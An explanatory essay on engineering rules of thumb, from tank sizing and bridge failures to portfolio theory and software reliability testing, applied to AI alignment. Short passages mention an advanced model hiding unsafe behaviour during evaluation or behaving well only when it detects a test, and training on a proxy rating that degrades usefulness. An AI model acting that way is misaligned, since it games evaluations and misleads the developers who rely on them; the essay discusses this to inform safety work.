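# The value and danger of rules of thumb when building systems we cannot yet analyze

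## What is a rule of thumb, and when do builders have nothing better?

A rule of thumb, or heuristic, is guidance, based on experience or plausibility, on how to build or decide something, with no guarantee that it will work. Engineers in every discipline use such rules, mostly to save time, because a rule can give a rough answer in seconds when a calculation would take an afternoon. But people who build large programs, new drugs and artificial intelligence (AI) systems often choose designs by rules of thumb because they cannot derive how their products will behave in every condition of use. Work on AI alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, relies on many such rules. Following one may lower the risk of harm, or it may only give the builders false confidence.

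### Koen's definition

Billy Vaughn Koen (1994), in *How the Academic Community Views Continuing Education*, described a heuristic as a plausible aid to problem solving that is nonetheless "unjustified, incapable of justification, and potentially fallible". Koen, an engineering professor at the University of Texas at Austin, offered "rule of thumb" as a near-synonym. In his example, civil engineers at the Naval Academy were taught to estimate the cost of a building by working out its size and weight in concrete and multiplying by the price of hamburger meat, or of sirloin if the building has a lot of electrical work. Beef prices don't determine construction prices, so the rule works only while the two rise and fall together, and a builder can't tell from the rule when they have stopped doing so.

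Koen equated engineering design with using heuristics to bring about the best change in a poorly understood situation with the resources available. *Engineering Method*, an encyclopedia article based on Koen's 2003 book, counts even mathematical equations as heuristics, alongside advice such as making only small changes to designs that already work. SEBoK's *Systems Engineering Heuristics*, a systems engineering reference, summarises Koen's further claim that heuristics are the only guide to action in uncertain situations, and that the set a profession accepts at a given time is its "state of the art".

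That definition is very wide. The blog post *a critique of koen* (2011) includes a critic's objection that it also fits someone betting on horses. Koen replied, in effect, that the gambler uses gambling heuristics, while the definition means engineering ones. This excludes gamblers but doesn't help anyone tell good heuristics from bad. If the equations of mechanics and the price of hamburger both count as heuristics, the word no longer identifies the guidance that needs the most checking. For questions of safety, it helps to reserve "rule of thumb" for guidance that no well-tested theory supports in the case at hand.

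A rule of thumb is "incapable of justification" in the sense that no argument can prove it will hold in every future case. People can still collect evidence on how often it held in past cases, and some rules have far more of this evidence than others.

### Sizing a tank

Storage tanks in chemical plants show how ordinary these rules are. A common rule is to provide thirty days' capacity for raw materials and products. Another sets a tank's orientation and support by its volume. Tanks below 3.8 cubic metres stand upright on legs, those from 3.8 to 38 lie on their sides on concrete supports, and larger ones stand upright on a concrete pad. These thresholds are 1,000 and 10,000 US gallons converted to metric. Such round numbers suggest convenience and habit, since no physical law changes at those volumes.

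The thirty-day rule leaves out a good deal that affects the right inventory. Stephen Hall, a chemical process engineer, lists factors including the size of the delivery trucks or rail cars, weekend shutdowns and the time that stock must wait for inspection. AIChE's conference presentation *An Introduction to Low Pressure Storage Tanks* (2015) likewise warned that rule-of-thumb sizing often overlooks scenarios that designers should consider. A reader in Chemical Engineering's *Letters* disputed the statement that a tank's height does not exceed 1.5 times its diameter. The reader wrote that this may hold only where land is cheap, and that squat tanks leave more unusable liquid at the bottom than tall ones.

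The dispute is about the rule's scope, the range of systems and conditions in which it has been shown to work. Engineering New Zealand (2021), a professional body, gives a rule for timber pole retaining walls whose scope is unusually clear. Each pole extends as far below ground as above it, its diameter is a tenth of its height above ground, and the poles are about a metre apart. The proportions change if the ground behind the wall slopes too steeply or carries an extra load, or if the wall has a vehicle barrier on top.

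Chemical engineers accept a lot of error in return for speed. Woods (2007), in *Rules of Thumb in Engineering Practice*, puts the accuracy of equipment-sizing rules at within a factor of ten, and usually a factor of four. They can afford this because they check. Lee, in *Heuristics (“Rules of Thumb”)*, a set of university lecture slides, compared such rules with a worked design for a distillation column, a tower that separates liquids by their boiling points:

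| Quantity | Worked design | Rules of thumb |
|---|---|---|
| Diameter | 1.5 m | 1.48–1.64 m |
| Number of trays | 42 | 43 |
| Pressure drop | 0.30 bar | 0.30 bar |
| Reflux ratio (liquid returned to the column per unit of product drawn off at the top) | 1.75 | 1.26–1.58 |

Three of the four agree closely, and the comparison exposes the one that does not.

Engineers also make new rules by checking their predictions. *Utilizing Experience-Based Principles to Confirm the Suitability of a Process Design*, a set of course slides from the Saudi university KFUPM, gives three steps: predict, authenticate, and re-evaluate. In Lee's example, water flowing through a pipe transfers heat at a known rate of 5,250 watts per square metre per degree. The engineer predicts the same rate for hotter, faster water, then applies the standard equation and gets about 14,300. The prediction was off by a factor of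 2.7, and working out why yields a better rule for water. The authenticating step needs an equation, a simulation or operating data, so a builder who has none of these can't check the prediction.

Hall's *Rules of Thumb*, an article on pipe sizing, advises engineers to learn how a rule was derived before they apply it. Engineers often choose a pipe by the speed of the liquid, 1 to 4 metres per second, or by the loss of pressure, 20 to 80 kilopascals per hundred metres. Hall's charts show that these rules can conflict. At 2 metres per second, the loss per hundred metres is about 10 kilopascals in a twelve-inch pipe and over 125 in a one-inch pipe, so a designer who follows the speed rule can end up below or above the recommended pressure loss. Hall's advice is sound for pipes, but many rules for software, drugs and AI have no derivation to learn.

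### Four kinds of rule

Four kinds of rules of thumb, which direct builders in different ways, appear in nearly every field. Woods's guidance on controlling a chemical process includes examples of most of them.

- A filter rejects designs that have a certain feature. An engineer might turn down a control scheme in which some controllers stop working whenever an operator switches others to manual.
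- A safety margin is a factor by which builders keep a design or dose away from the point where they expect harm. Structural engineers commonly make each member of a building able to carry twice its design load, and drug developers apply a margin when they set the first dose for human volunteers.
- A prescribed practice is something to do every time, such as giving every process four levels of control: the basic controls, an alarm system, a safety interlock that shuts things down, and a relief system.
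- A prohibition forbids an action. Engineers may fit a manual bypass around a control valve, for instance, but must never let it compromise the safety interlock.

Filters and prohibitions can look alike because both rule things out, but a filter applies to a proposed design, while a prohibition applies to what the builders may do. Many working rules combine more than one kind. For example, a company may prescribe a test and then use the result as a filter.

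### What it means that nobody can yet analyze a system

A beam is a system that engineers can analyze. Suppose a rectangular timber beam of length L, width b and height h rests on supports at both ends and carries a load P at its middle. The greatest bending moment, which measures how hard the load bends the beam, is PL/4, and dividing it by bh²/6 gives the greatest stress in the wood. With a span of 4 metres, a load of 10,000 newtons and a section 0.1 metres wide and 0.3 metres high, the moment is 10,000 newton-metres and the stress is about 6.7 megapascals. If the timber breaks at 20 megapascals, the beam has a safety factor of three. Doubling the load doubles the stress, so an engineer can use a test at one load to predict the stress at smaller ones.

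The Scottish engineer Thomas Telford (1757–1834) designed roads, ports and the Menai Bridge, which still stands, without calculation in the modern sense. According to an Engineering New Zealand article, he relied on experience, rules of thumb and scale models. The same article gives the repeated failures at Beauvais Cathedral as an example of what happens when designers go beyond the conditions in which their rules are valid.

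Anyone who builds a system that nobody can yet analyze is in roughly Telford's position. No theory predicts the system's behaviour well enough to settle whether it is safe. Testing covers only a small part of the ways people will use it, and its failures may be rare or appear long after the tests end. A theory may arrive later, as it did for beams.

Large programs meet this description even though every instruction has an exact meaning, because there are too many cases to test. A routine that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, about 18 billion billion, and a machine running a billion tests a second would need about 585 years to try them all. The tester can't fill in the gaps between tests, as one can with the beam, because a program may handle 1,000 and 1,002 correctly and crash on 1,001. A formal proof can cover every input, but it establishes only that the program meets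 its written specification, which may be wrong.

Chemists know the exact molecule in a new drug but still cannot calculate what it will do in a human body. They have to try it, and trials are small compared with the population that will take the drug. If n patients take it and none suffers a certain harm, the true rate of that harm could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence. This is approximately the value of p at which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. A trial of 3,000 people with no cases therefore cannot rule out a harm that strikes one patient in a thousand, and it cannot reveal harms that take ten years to develop.

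Very rare failures require far more testing. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) cites commercial aviation's target of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. To support that figure by testing alone, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours without a catastrophe, or about 340,000 years of flight. Aircraft makers can also analyze the design. Navaie offers the figure only as an analogy for AI, because alignment researchers lack the accident statistics, well-defined ways of failing and stable conditions that would make such a number meaningful.

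Neural networks, the systems behind modern AI, combine these difficulties. Their developers can read every number inside a network and still not know why it produced a particular answer. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, repeats co-founder Chris Olah's description of such systems as "grown more than they are built". Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, have had some success with narrow questions. The speaker in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* said the field's older ambition of near-complete understanding had been useless, and credited a useful result to a simple comparison of a network's internal activity on two prompts. Proving that an AI system meets its specification is still a research goal, listed in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025).

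Navaie argues that no finite set of tests can give comprehensive assurance for a general-purpose AI system, because the range of possible inputs and outputs has no practical limit. An advanced model might also hide unsafe behaviour during evaluation, a problem engineers do not face when they test a beam. Navaie does not conclude that testing is pointless. Clinical trials cannot cover every patient either, but standards of evidence have made claims about treatments more reliable.

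### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network that produces text. It uses billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn a stretch of text into a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). To write, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

Training begins with pretraining on a vast collection of text. At each position, a program compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.2, the error is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. If it gave 0.9, the error is about 0.1. The program then computes how the error would change with each weight and moves every weight a tiny step in the direction that reduces it. After trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any text plausibly, though no one has written a rule for any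 particular answer. Developers usually then train the model on examples of good replies so that it behaves like an assistant.

In reinforcement learning (RL), by contrast, the model produces its own outputs, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In one common form, the model writes eight answers to a mathematics problem and a checker gives 1 to each correct answer and 0 to the rest. If two are correct, the average score is 0.25. Training then makes the tokens in those two answers more likely, because they scored above average, and the tokens in the other six less likely. When a checker can't score the answers, developers often use human ratings or a second model trained to predict them. Either way, the score is a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what people care about. For example, a model can reach a correct answer through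 bad reasoning, and a rater can prefer a confident but false reply.

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought (CoT), before they answer or act. Developers can score the chain of thought directly or score only the outcome. In the mathematics example, training shapes the reasoning even when nobody grades it, because its tokens become more or less probable along with the answer. People also read the chain of thought to look for misbehaviour. Monitorability is how well an observer can tell from a model's reasoning or actions that it is misbehaving, and nothing in the training procedure guarantees that monitorability will stay high.

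### Trusting a bad rule and discarding a good one

Builders who have only rules of thumb can trust a bad rule or discard a good one. Trusting a bad rule leaves people exposed to the harm the rule was supposed to prevent. Following the rule can also give builders false confidence, the belief that a system is safer than the evidence supports. Discarding a good rule removes protection, and the loss is easy to miss because nobody keeps a list of the accidents a rule prevented.

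Professional custom does not protect builders from either mistake. *Engineering Method* sets out Koen's Rule of Judgment, which is to judge an engineer by the best practice at the time of the design, since any design made under uncertainty may fail. This is fair to the engineer, but a whole profession can trust a bad rule, and users suffer the same harm whether or not anyone was to blame.

How much evidence a rule needs depends on how much builders would lose from each mistake. Let p be the probability that the rule works, B the loss from keeping it if it is bad, and G the loss from discarding it if it is good. Keeping the rule has the lower expected loss when p is greater than B/(B + G). If the loss from keeping a bad rule is nine times the loss from discarding a good one, builders should be more than 90% sure that the rule works before they keep it. If the losses are reversed, as with an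 easy precaution against a terrible accident, they only need to be more than 10% sure.

Navaie argues that the burden of proof in alignment is sharply asymmetric because some possible harms are irreversible, and that researchers should examine every safety claim as though it were false. This standard applies to claims of safety, and it is no reason to reject an easy precaution supported only by weak evidence. A plant manager can install an extra alarm that might help, without counting on it when deciding whether the plant is safe to run.

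## Why can a rule work when nobody can explain it, and what makes it fail?

Builders can install an alarm on weak evidence if it takes little effort, but before they count on a rule that no theory supports, they need some other reason to expect it to work. One possible reason is that the rule fits a regularity in the world, even if its users can't describe that regularity. Baseball outfielders can catch a high ball by watching it and running at whatever speed keeps the angle of their gaze constant. They don't need to know the ball's speed, its spin or the wind. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009), a review of psychological research on such rules, argues that no heuristic is good or bad in itself, because its accuracy depends on the environment where people use it.

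### Why a cruder rule can predict better

People usually defend rules of thumb as a trade, in which they give up some accuracy to save effort. Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that a simple rule can be the more accurate choice even when information and computation cost nothing. Their reason is statistical. Imagine fitting a method of prediction to many different samples of data. Bias is the gap between the method's average prediction and the truth. Variance measures how much its predictions scatter from one sample to the next, and noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict. Together they make up the expected error:

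expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Suppose a certain kind of pump lasts 12 years on average and a rule of thumb puts its life at 10. The rule has a bias of 2 years and no variance, because it gives the same answer every time, so its expected squared error in estimating the average life is 4. An engineer could instead average the lifetimes of n pumps. If lifetimes have a standard deviation of 6 years, this estimate has no bias and a variance of 36/n, which is also its expected squared error. With four pumps that error is 9, so the rule does better even though it is wrong. With nine pumps the two methods tie, and with 36 the average is clearly better. But an engineer with only four pumps can't confirm that the rule is off by just two years, so the shortage of data that makes a crude rule useful also makes it hard to check.

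Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate the same effect with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves of increasing flexibility to samples of 30 days. More flexible curves fitted the sampled days more closely, but a fairly simple one, a polynomial of degree 4, best predicted the other days. The most flexible curves had fitted random variation in the sample, which statisticians call overfitting.

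Across 20 studies, two simple rules also predicted new cases more accurately on average than multiple regression, the standard way of giving weights to several predictors. Regression had fitted the old cases better. The tasks were comparisons, such as which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. Tallying means counting the cues in favour of each option and ignoring how much each cue matters. Take-the-best means going through the cues from the most reliable to the least and deciding on the first one that separates the options. Take-the-best needed only 2.4 cues on average, against 7.7 for tallying and regression.

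Early research suggested that tallying does well when the outcome is hard to predict, the cues overlap, and there are at most ten cases for each cue. Builders of a new kind of system are often in that position. But Gigerenzer and Brighton also constructed an artificial environment in which take-the-best had no bias and still did worse than a more elaborate version of itself. Researchers could score all these comparisons because they knew the right answers, while people who adopt a rule to prevent a rare catastrophe may have no scored cases.

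Squared error is also a poor measure of danger. It weights overestimates and underestimates equally, but overestimating a beam's strength may kill someone, while underestimating it wastes timber. Engineers therefore add a safety margin, which is a deliberate bias.

### Splitting money equally

Under the crude 1/N rule, investors put an equal share of their money into each of N assets. The more precise mean-variance method, which Harry Markowitz published in 1952, calculates the shares that give the best balance between expected return and risk. The method is optimal if the inputs are right, but for 50 assets an investor must estimate 50 expected returns, 50 variances and 1,225 covariances, which measure how each pair of assets moves together.

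DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, tested 14 models, including the mean-variance method and refinements meant to reduce its errors, on seven sets of market data. None was consistently better than 1/N. An earlier draft, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal's *1/N* (2006), includes monthly Sharpe ratios, which divide the average return above a riskless asset by the volatility of the returns:

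| Assets | Mean-variance, data used for fitting | Mean-variance, new data | 1/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| US industry sectors | 0.385 | 0.079 | 0.188 |
| International share indexes | 0.209 | −0.072 | 0.128 |

The optimal portfolio of US sectors did about twice as well as the equal split on the data used to fit it, but less than half as well on new data.

Small errors in estimated returns can cause mean-variance optimization to produce extreme portfolios. Suppose two assets each have an expected return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, and their returns have a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio is half of each. If the investor wrongly estimates the first return at 9%, the method sets the holdings in proportion to 9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08 and 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91. Dividing each by their sum, 0.17, gives 635% of the investor's wealth in the first asset and −535% in the second, though the estimate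 was off by only one percentage point and the two assets have identical prospects.

More data would reduce such errors, but DeMiguel and colleagues estimate that, for US shares, an investor would need about 3,000 months of it for 25 assets and 6,000 months, or 500 years, for 50. Investors typically use five or ten years. Yuan and Zhou, in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, consider this a serious problem for investment theory because nobody has that much data.

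Gigerenzer has retold the 500-year figure as a story about the power of simple rules, but Collins warns in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* that the research behind it is messier. DeMiguel and colleagues said in their draft that they were using 1/N, an equal split across assets, as a benchmark, not recommending it. They expected optimization to win when there are few assets, long records, and an optimal portfolio that is truly much better than an equal split. Their results are good evidence against fitting an elaborate model to scarce data, but much weaker evidence that equal splitting is wise in general.

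### When experience deserves trust

Most rules of thumb come from someone's experience, so it matters whether that person could have learned anything from it. Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman, two psychologists who began with opposite attitudes to expertise, examined this question together in 2009. Klein had studied fire commanders, who often chose a good plan without comparing it with any other. Kahneman had assessed officer candidates for the Israeli army and felt sure of his assessments, even though the training school's statistics showed that they predicted almost nothing.

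Kahneman and Klein agree in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that skilled judgment requires an environment regular enough to provide valid cues and an adequate opportunity to learn them. Learning them takes prolonged practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal", according to Global Crisis Blog's (2009) account of their conclusion. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before blood tests did, but at first couldn't say how. Interviewers identified the cues by taking the nurses through particular cases. Some of the cues were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

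Without those conditions, experience can make people confident and wrong. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who felt patients' tongues to confirm hunches about who was developing typhoid. Because the physician didn't wash between patients, the examinations infected them and made the hunches come true. People can't distinguish such a hunch from a nurse's by how certain they feel, because they have no inner sign of where an intuition came from.

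The same professional can have real skill at one task and little at another. Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature better than hail. Builders of poorly understood systems probably have similarly patchy skill:

- Programmers see many ordinary bugs within minutes of running the code. They may wait years for a failure that needs a rare combination of inputs.
- Doctors running a trial can see an acute reaction in hours, but not a cancer that takes a decade to appear.
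- AI developers get quick feedback on whether a change to training improves a test score. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, the feedback on its safety is quick and misleading, like the physician's.

New generations of AI models also change the environment, so developers may have little time to learn the cues before they go out of date. Rules for frequent, visible faults therefore deserve more trust than rules for rare or hidden ones, even when the same experienced people wrote both.

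When experts have some knowledge, a fixed rule based on their judgments can be more accurate than they are. Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment in which 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg built a formula to imitate each clinician, and on new cases the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to consistency, since a clinician may judge the same case differently on different days. In the terms of the pump example, the formula has less variance.

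### Errors that have a pattern

In *Evolution and the Metabolism of Error*, the philosopher of biology William Wimsatt argues that a heuristic's errors are "not random but systematically biased". It fails in certain kinds of case, often in a consistent direction. Someone who understands how it works can therefore predict where it will fail, and can sometimes work back from a set of errors to the heuristic that produced them. Wimsatt compares heuristics to biological adaptations. The caterpillar of the goldtail moth climbs towards light, which in spring brings it to new leaves at the top of the plant. In a maze with light at one end and leaves at the other, the same tendency takes it away from its food.

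Geneticists have used patterns in a rule's errors to improve their models. According to an essay on Wimsatt's 2007 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, early researchers estimated the distance between two genes on a chromosome from how often offspring inherited them separately. They assumed that these frequencies would add up along the chromosome, but for distant genes the observed frequency sometimes fell short of the sum, because chromosomes can exchange segments more than once and a second exchange can hide the first. Geneticists could correct for this error because they knew its direction and cause.

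Engineers can look for similar errors in their own rules. A review in American Scientist (2008) quotes Wimsatt's observation that simple models often treat a system as isolated, or its surroundings as constant. A builder who derives a rule from laboratory tests should therefore expect errors when the surroundings change. But to find where a rule goes wrong, builders must either understand how it works or have a good collection of its failures. Without a theory, they have only the failures, and there may be very few for a rule meant to prevent rare disasters.

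### Stretching a design that worked

Bridge engineers have a long record of failures from which to draw such a map. Brady, in *The 30-year failure cycle*, reports a 1977 study in which Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker examined 143 structural accidents. They picked out several famous collapses in which engineers had followed the accepted design method of the day. The cause, Sibly and Walker concluded, was "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour". Some effect had mattered little in the early examples of a design. As engineers built larger versions, the effect grew until it brought a bridge down. Henry Petroski, an engineer and historian writing in American Scientist (2004), gives details of the main cases:

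- The Dee Bridge in Britain, which fell in 1847, had cast-iron beams with wrought-iron ties as an extra precaution. The ties actually added to the compression and bending in the beams, which buckled sideways. At almost 100 feet it had the longest span of its type. The inspector who passed it disliked the design, but virtually admitted to approving it because so many similar bridges seemed to have succeeded.
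- The Tay Bridge in Scotland lost its highest girders and a train in a storm in 1879. Its designer had assumed a maximum wind force barely a fifth of what the bridge may have met that night.
- The Quebec Bridge in Canada collapsed during construction in 1907 when parts under compression buckled. Its main span of 1,800 feet would have beaten the record by almost 100 feet. Of the 86 workers present, 11 survived.

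The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State fits the pattern best. In the nineteenth century John Roebling, designer of the Brooklyn Bridge, studied suspension bridges that the wind had destroyed, and added stiffening trusses and diagonal stays to his own. These worked so well that later engineers stopped worrying about wind and regarded the stays as redundant. By 1940 they had built Tacoma Narrows with a central span of 2,800 feet, according to the Open University's *Tacoma Narrows suspension bridge failure*, and a deck weighing less than 6,000 pounds per foot. The deck of the earlier George Washington Bridge weighed 31,000 pounds per foot. Other slender bridges had already swayed in ways their designers hadn't expected, but the engineers went ahead with Tacoma Narrows. It fell in 1940 in a wind of 42 miles per hour.

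An effect that stays hidden at small sizes can make a rule fail at larger ones. Suppose a slender column of a certain thickness crushes under 1,000 kilonewtons whatever its length, but buckles under a load that falls with the square of its length. If the buckling load is 4,000 kilonewtons at 5 metres, a builder who tests 5-metre columns to destruction sees only crushing, and may reasonably adopt a rule of loading columns to 500 kilonewtons, for a safety margin of two. At 15 metres the column buckles at 4,000/9, or about 444 kilonewtons. The rule allows that load because its margin was based only on crushing. Drug developers met a similar problem in 2006 with TGN1412, which made volunteers gravely ill at a dose far below one that animals had tolerated.

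The bridge study is better evidence for this mechanism than for any rate of failure, because Sibly and Walker started from accidents and had no comparison with designs that engineers stretched just as far without a collapse. The Tay bridge also fits the mechanism less well, because none of its spans was longer than those of existing bridges. Sibly and Walker noticed that the big failures came about 30 years apart, perhaps because each generation of engineers forgets the limits of the methods it inherits, but they offered this only as a point for discussion. Petroski had used the pattern to suggest a dramatic failure around 2000, probably of a cable-stayed bridge, but none occurred. He then counted as failures two footbridges, in Paris and London, that had to close because they swayed sideways under pedestrians. The footbridges do illustrate a neglected effect becoming important, but the prediction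 is hard to prove wrong if the type of bridge and the definition of failure can be changed afterward.

### Optimizing a proxy

When people optimize a proxy, they can leave the range in which a rule works without deciding to, whereas designers at least decide to build a longer bridge. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it a target.

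Suppose that raters give an AI model's reply one point for each fact it contains. Each fact is worth 6 units to the reader, but longer replies are harder to use, and with n facts this costs the reader n² units. The reply's usefulness is therefore 6n − n²:

| Facts (and rating) | Usefulness to the reader |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 0 |
| 7 | −7 |

A developer compares replies containing one, two or three facts and finds that the higher-rated reply is always more useful, so the developer adopts the rating as a proxy for usefulness. Training for high ratings then makes the replies longer. The rating rises with each added fact, but a reply with six facts is no more useful than a blank page, and a reply with seven is worse than a blank page. The developer's comparison was correct for replies with up to three facts, but training produced replies with more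 facts than the developer had tested.

In the portfolio study, a mean-variance investor maximizes estimated performance as a proxy for future performance. The calculation favours assets whose returns the investor has overestimated, so it partly selects for the largest errors. In the international data, the recommended holding of US shares ranged from −105,096% to +32,176% of the investor's wealth. DeMiguel and colleagues found that forbidding short sales, which are bets that an asset will fall, substantially reduced the trading required by the mean-variance method and some of its refinements. However, it improved their Sharpe ratios only modestly and didn't make them consistently better than 1/N. Limiting how hard people can optimize a proxy may therefore rule out the most extreme choices without making the proxy accurate.

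### The rule that is nearly always right

Some rules fail so rarely that people stop checking whether they contain any information. In "Heuristics That Almost Always Work", a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagines an island whose volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Honest experts study the lava and sometimes raise a false alarm. Others secretly consult a rock marked "THE VOLCANO IS NOT ERUPTING". The queen punishes false alarms and promotes the confident experts. After several centuries, all her advisers are using the rock, and when the volcano erupts, everyone dies.

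If a volcano has a 0.1% chance of erupting each year, an expert who always says "no eruption" has about a 97% chance (0.999³⁰) of a spotless 30-year career. An honest expert who detects 80% of coming eruptions and raises a false alarm in 5% of quiet years has only about a 21% chance, so anyone who promotes people for being right most often will usually choose the wrong one. The honest expert's warnings are still valuable. A warning raises the chance of an eruption from 0.1% to about 1.6%, which justifies an evacuation if being caught in the eruption would be more than about 63 times as bad as leaving. A quiet career is also weak evidence that the volcano is safe, since 30 years without an eruption would be unsurprising even at several times the risk.

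Several experts who use the same rule make matters worse, because their agreement looks like independent evidence. If three honest experts with separate methods all said "no eruption", each answer would multiply the odds of an eruption by 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. Together they would cut the risk from 1 in 1,000 to roughly 1 in 107,000. Three experts who all consult the rock leave it at 1 in 1,000. Someone who mistakes the second group for the first would underestimate the risk by a factor of about a hundred.

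Scientists can make this mistake without deceit. Wimsatt uses the term "pseudo-robustness" for agreement between sources that are not truly independent, and Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives an example from evolutionary biology. Many models seemed to agree that natural selection between groups has little effect, but they commonly assumed that migrants from every group mix in a single pool before forming new groups, which virtually guarantees that result. A queen with three reassuring advisers could ask each one what they had examined and what evidence would have led them to the opposite answer.

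## Did the early rules of software engineering make programs more reliable?

People who build critical software have to vouch that it will almost never fail. In aviation, the target is no more than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, mention a processor for urban trains with a target of one per trillion. The aviation target is reasonable given how much aircraft fly. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies about 100 million hours in 30 years, so a system that only just meets the target has about a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe somewhere in that fleet, and each aircraft carries many such systems.

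Mechanical engineers reach high reliability partly by making parts stronger than they need to be and by changing proven designs a little at a time. Littlewood and Strigini explain why programmers gain less from these methods. Software doesn't wear out, so its failures come from design mistakes, which are hard to avoid. Programmers often use software to do something new, and then they can learn little from earlier designs. A program may also cope well with heavy use but fail on one odd combination of events, so programmers often can't identify a stress to add a safety margin against. Software engineers turned instead to rules about how to write and check programs.

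### How much failure-free testing can show

Software engineers would need such rules less if they could test a program until they trusted it, but the 3/n bound for drug trials also limits what testing can show about software, with hours in place of patients. If a program averages a constant λ failures per hour, its chance of running for n hours without failing is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λ is about 3/n. After 1,000 hours without a failure, testers can therefore conclude only that the program probably fails less than once in 333 hours. Showing that a program meets the aircraft target takes three billion such hours. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table from the international safety standard IEC 61508 that contains the same figure.

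Running many copies at once shortens the wait, but not by enough. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered a system with one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails about once in ten billion hours. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated how long testers would wait, on average, to see a single failure:

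| Copies on test | Average wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They added that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

Littlewood and Strigini asked how long a program is likely to keep running after a clean test. Suppose that every failure rate seems equally plausible beforehand. After t₀ hours without failure, the plausibility of each rate λ is proportional to e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of survival, e^(−λt), over all these rates gives

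probability of surviving t more hours = t₀/(t₀ + t)

If engineers have no other grounds for confidence, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000, a 9% chance of another 10,000, and about one chance in a million of another billion. Engineers who do have other grounds can start from a more favourable belief, but then the test adds little. If they test for 1,000 hours and want an even chance of a million hours without failure, they must more or less believe before the test that the program can run that long.

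Testers normally repair the faults they find, so a program improves during testing. The improvement slows because the faults that show up most often are removed first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analyzed, total testing time increased nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure increased less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement of one experimental program to a rate of one failure per billion hours. Programmers would have to remove about 17 faults, and removing the last one would take 42 years of testing, assuming a slow program that handles one input a minute in service and tests that run a thousand times faster.

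Daniels and Tudor reject the assumption of a constant failure rate for most software. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February and starts running on 1 March 2016. By the end of 28 February 2020 it has run for 35,040 hours without failing. The 3/n bound puts its failure rate below one in 11,700 hours, yet it is certain to fail the next day. A million copies that run for an hour each cannot reveal a fault that appears in the second hour. Daniels and Tudor offer these examples as objections to the statistics, but the examples make testing look even less adequate, since even the discouraging 3/n bound holds only if future use resembles the test.

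### Standards that prescribe practices

Since testing could not establish the required failure rates, regulators asked developers to show that they had worked in an approved way. DO-178, the standard for software in civil aircraft, gives guidance on good practice and documentation. The committee that wrote the current version warned that developing software to one of its levels does not imply a failure rate (quoted in Daniels and Tudor). IEC 61508 has four "safety integrity levels", and the higher levels require stricter practices. The top level corresponds to between one and ten dangerous failures per billion hours of continuous use. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) called it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on what they could claim about a system after following the practices for its level. Littlewood and Strigini thought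 it reasonable to follow good practice, but found little hard evidence that it improved the chances of success.

They also distinguished two claims that standards tend to mix, that a program has no faults and that it rarely fails. Most recommended practices aim to prevent or remove faults, so following them is evidence that the program may have none, but not evidence of how often it will fail if a fault remains. Suppose a careful process gives a 90% chance that a program has no dangerous faults, and programs with such faults fail once in 10,000 hours. The average failure rate is then 0.1 × 1/10,000, or one failure in 100,000 hours, which is 10,000 times the aircraft target.

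A method's track record provides some reassurance, but building one takes many projects. If engineers start with no opinion about a method's success rate and it then succeeds in all of n projects, the probability that it will succeed in the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes give a probability of 90%, and reaching 99.9% would take 998. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini considered even these figures optimistic, because the next project may differ from the others and because few developers had measured whether past projects reached the required reliability.

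Daniels and Tudor defend DO-178 on its record. When they wrote, nearly 30 years after DO-178B came out in 1992, about 27,000 commercial jets were in service. They report that in all that time no jet was destroyed in passenger service because software developed to DO-178B failed to meet its requirements. At about 3,300 hours a year each, the rate in Littlewood and Strigini's example fleet, 27,000 jets would take about 33 years to log three billion hours. The fleet was smaller in earlier years, so the true total is lower, but it is still on the scale that the 3/n bound requires.

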